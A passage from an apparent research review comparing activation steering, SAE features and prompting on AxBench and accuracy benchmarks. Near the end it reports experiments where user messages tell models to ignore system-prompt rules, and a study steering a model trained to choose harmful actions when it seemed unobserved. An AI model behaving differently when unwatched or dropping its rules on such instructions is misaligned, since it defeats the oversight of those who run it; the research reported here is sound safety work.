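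*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) used one procedure to compare LoRA with a "shift adapter", a trained shift in activations, on all 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B. LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.021 to 0.072. Both scores are well above AxBench's figures for LoRA, but they can't be compared directly with those figures because the answers were half as long and the instructions were different.

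The ranking also depends on the task. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026), prompting was still the best method on AxBench, but the paper's steering method beat it on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods on three personality traits at equal coherence. Their token-specific method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100 in three models, while prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6. Ordinary difference vectors scored 29 to 35.

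Token-specific steering in every layer beat prompting on formatting instructions in only one of four models. It beat prompting in three of them once Heyman and Vandeputte left out instructions with a variable part, such as the number of sections to write, which a single vector cannot specify. Combining the two methods worked best. Prompting alone produced the right format in 62 to 86 per cent of cases across four models. Adding token-specific steering at one layer raised this to between 83 and 93 per cent, but coherence fell by up to 6 points.

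### Choosing SAE features by what they promote

Arad and colleagues argue that SAE features did badly on AxBench partly because researchers chose features by the texts that activate them. They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens its vector promotes most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

The **input score** is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the **output score**, they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the feature. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

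$$P = \left(1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right)\times\text{probability}.$$

The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without the amplification. Because the vocabulary is large, a token near the top of the ranking contributes almost exactly its probability.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 but its output score is almost zero, and strong steering with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few features scored high on both measures. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the model, and output scores were high mainly in the last third.

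On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score 1.9-fold at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2-fold at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered features with AxBench's published figures, not with their own unfiltered results.

Part of the remaining difference may come from how the scores are calculated. They average each rating over a concept's test answers and then take the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Averaging first can never give a lower score, and it can give a higher one. Suppose one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 and another has 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method, both answers get 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

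Filtering also removes concepts from the test. If a feature for apple trees fails the filter, the average no longer includes apple trees, but the user still can't steer towards them. The filtered score therefore measures how well SAEs steer where they have a suitable feature, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that poor labels were a larger problem. They matched SAE features to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by looking for features that were active on many tokens in posts with the tag and few tokens in other posts. The chosen features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well overall than prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. The tags were simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with them, so some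 of the gain came from easier targets.

Other work also supports checking a feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several tasks, ranking features by activation statistics alone missed the best ones for steering. Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, selected features with contrasting texts, checked which tokens they promote, and beat comparable methods that need no training. But a feature's effect on the next token does not guarantee that it can steer the model. *Look Before You Steer* discarded features that barely changed the output, yet found that 2.7 to 46 per cent of the rest, depending on the layer, did not respond at any tested strength.

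Arad and colleagues tested only SAE features, but the "John" neuron showed that the distinction between input and output applies to neurons too. They cite research on "prediction neurons", which promote coherent sets of tokens and appear after about the middle of a model. Shone and Dunlap later steered successfully with chosen neurons, which is evidence against Arad and colleagues' view that neurons are poor candidates for steering because many are polysemantic.

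An output score for neurons would have to cover both positive and negative activations and measure effects beyond the next token, on which Liu's arithmetic neuron had no effect. At the six seconds per feature that Arad and colleagues report, scoring all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for one sign would take 32 days on one GPU. A quicker screen, such as the J-lens, could first reduce the number of candidates.

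### Measured side effects

AxBench's relevance rating measures whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is correct. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* measured correctness with short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The researchers steered the models towards 50 concepts during these tests. The figures are for preference-trained vectors and give the percentage of correct answers.

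| Steering | Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | Gemma-2-9B, maths | Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 56.2 | 66.8 | 59.2 | 79.2 |
| Vector at every token | 41.3 | 4.2 | 39.2 | 6.9 |

Prompting also did some damage, so part of the loss comes from having to fit an irrelevant concept into the answer. Adding the vector at every token did far more damage, especially in maths. Errors can occur at many points in a written solution. If steering added a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each token, only 13 per cent of 200-token solutions would avoid one. Steering at four tokens did less damage, but in Gemma-2-9B it was also less successful at expressing the concept on these problems.

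*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found the same pattern with other methods. With the best baseline settings, steering at every token made the model break down on MMLU and produce fragments of web addresses. Steering only at the last prompt token avoided this.

The damage also varies with the target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty and compassion. One method kept the model within about 3 points of its normal MMLU score. Another lowered the score by about 4 points for compassion but 16 for honesty. The drop was larger for honesty because the method treated neutral text as insufficiently honest and steered it too.

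Steering can also make text less fluent. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), difference vectors raised perplexity in 9 of 12 scenarios. They also produced more incoherent or wrongly formatted answers than the paper's method, which uses predictions of the model's future behaviour.

A steering vector may change behaviours other than its target without making the text worse. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models towards each of 67 behaviours and measured the effects on the others. The similarity in direction between the behaviours' vectors explained at most 23 per cent of these side effects. The researchers report that a separate forecasting method could rank the side effects and predict whether each behaviour would become stronger or weaker. Without such a forecast, finding a vector's side effects requires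 testing the other behaviours directly.

### When steering may still be worth using

Steering works better than prompting when something in the conversation works against the instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested Gemma models on 20 rules like those in system prompts, with user messages that told the model to ignore them. They used a combined score from 0 to 2 for rule-following, relevance and fluency. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the RePS vector scored 0.870, while a written rule scored 0.427 when it came before the user's message and 0.171 when it came after. The 27-billion-parameter model followed written rules even less well, probably because it was better at obeying the user's instruction to ignore them.

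Without such messages, prompting kept a concept out of the text better than steering did, scoring 1.297 against 1.035 on the 12-billion-parameter model with a different set of concepts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* also found that applying vectors at every token resisted contrary instructions best but harmed general ability most.

In these experiments the user was uncooperative, not the model. Dunefsky and Cohan, by contrast, studied a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions in role-play when it seemed to be unobserved. Subtracting their best vector, which they had trained on a single harmless prompt, changed about 83 per cent of the harmful choices to harmless ones. This shows that steering can work on such a model, but it doesn't show that a written instruction would have failed.

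Prompting's higher score doesn't matter when testing a causal claim. An instruction to mention baseball changes thousands of activations at once, so its success cannot show what a single feature or neuron does. Jørgensen and Hansen used steering to check their feature labels, and steering with the labelled features produced the right topic almost as reliably as prompting did. They call steering "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in a product but still useful in research. They also found that AxBench's judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that clearly matched the label, so researchers should read some of the answers themselves.

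Saving space in the prompt is a weaker argument for steering vectors. A 100-token instruction takes up less than 0.1 per cent of a 128,000-token context window. A vector saves more space if it replaces a long list of examples, although training it may take dozens of examples. Longer inputs did not give vectors an advantage either. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, the written instruction still had the highest steering score in all three models with maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens.
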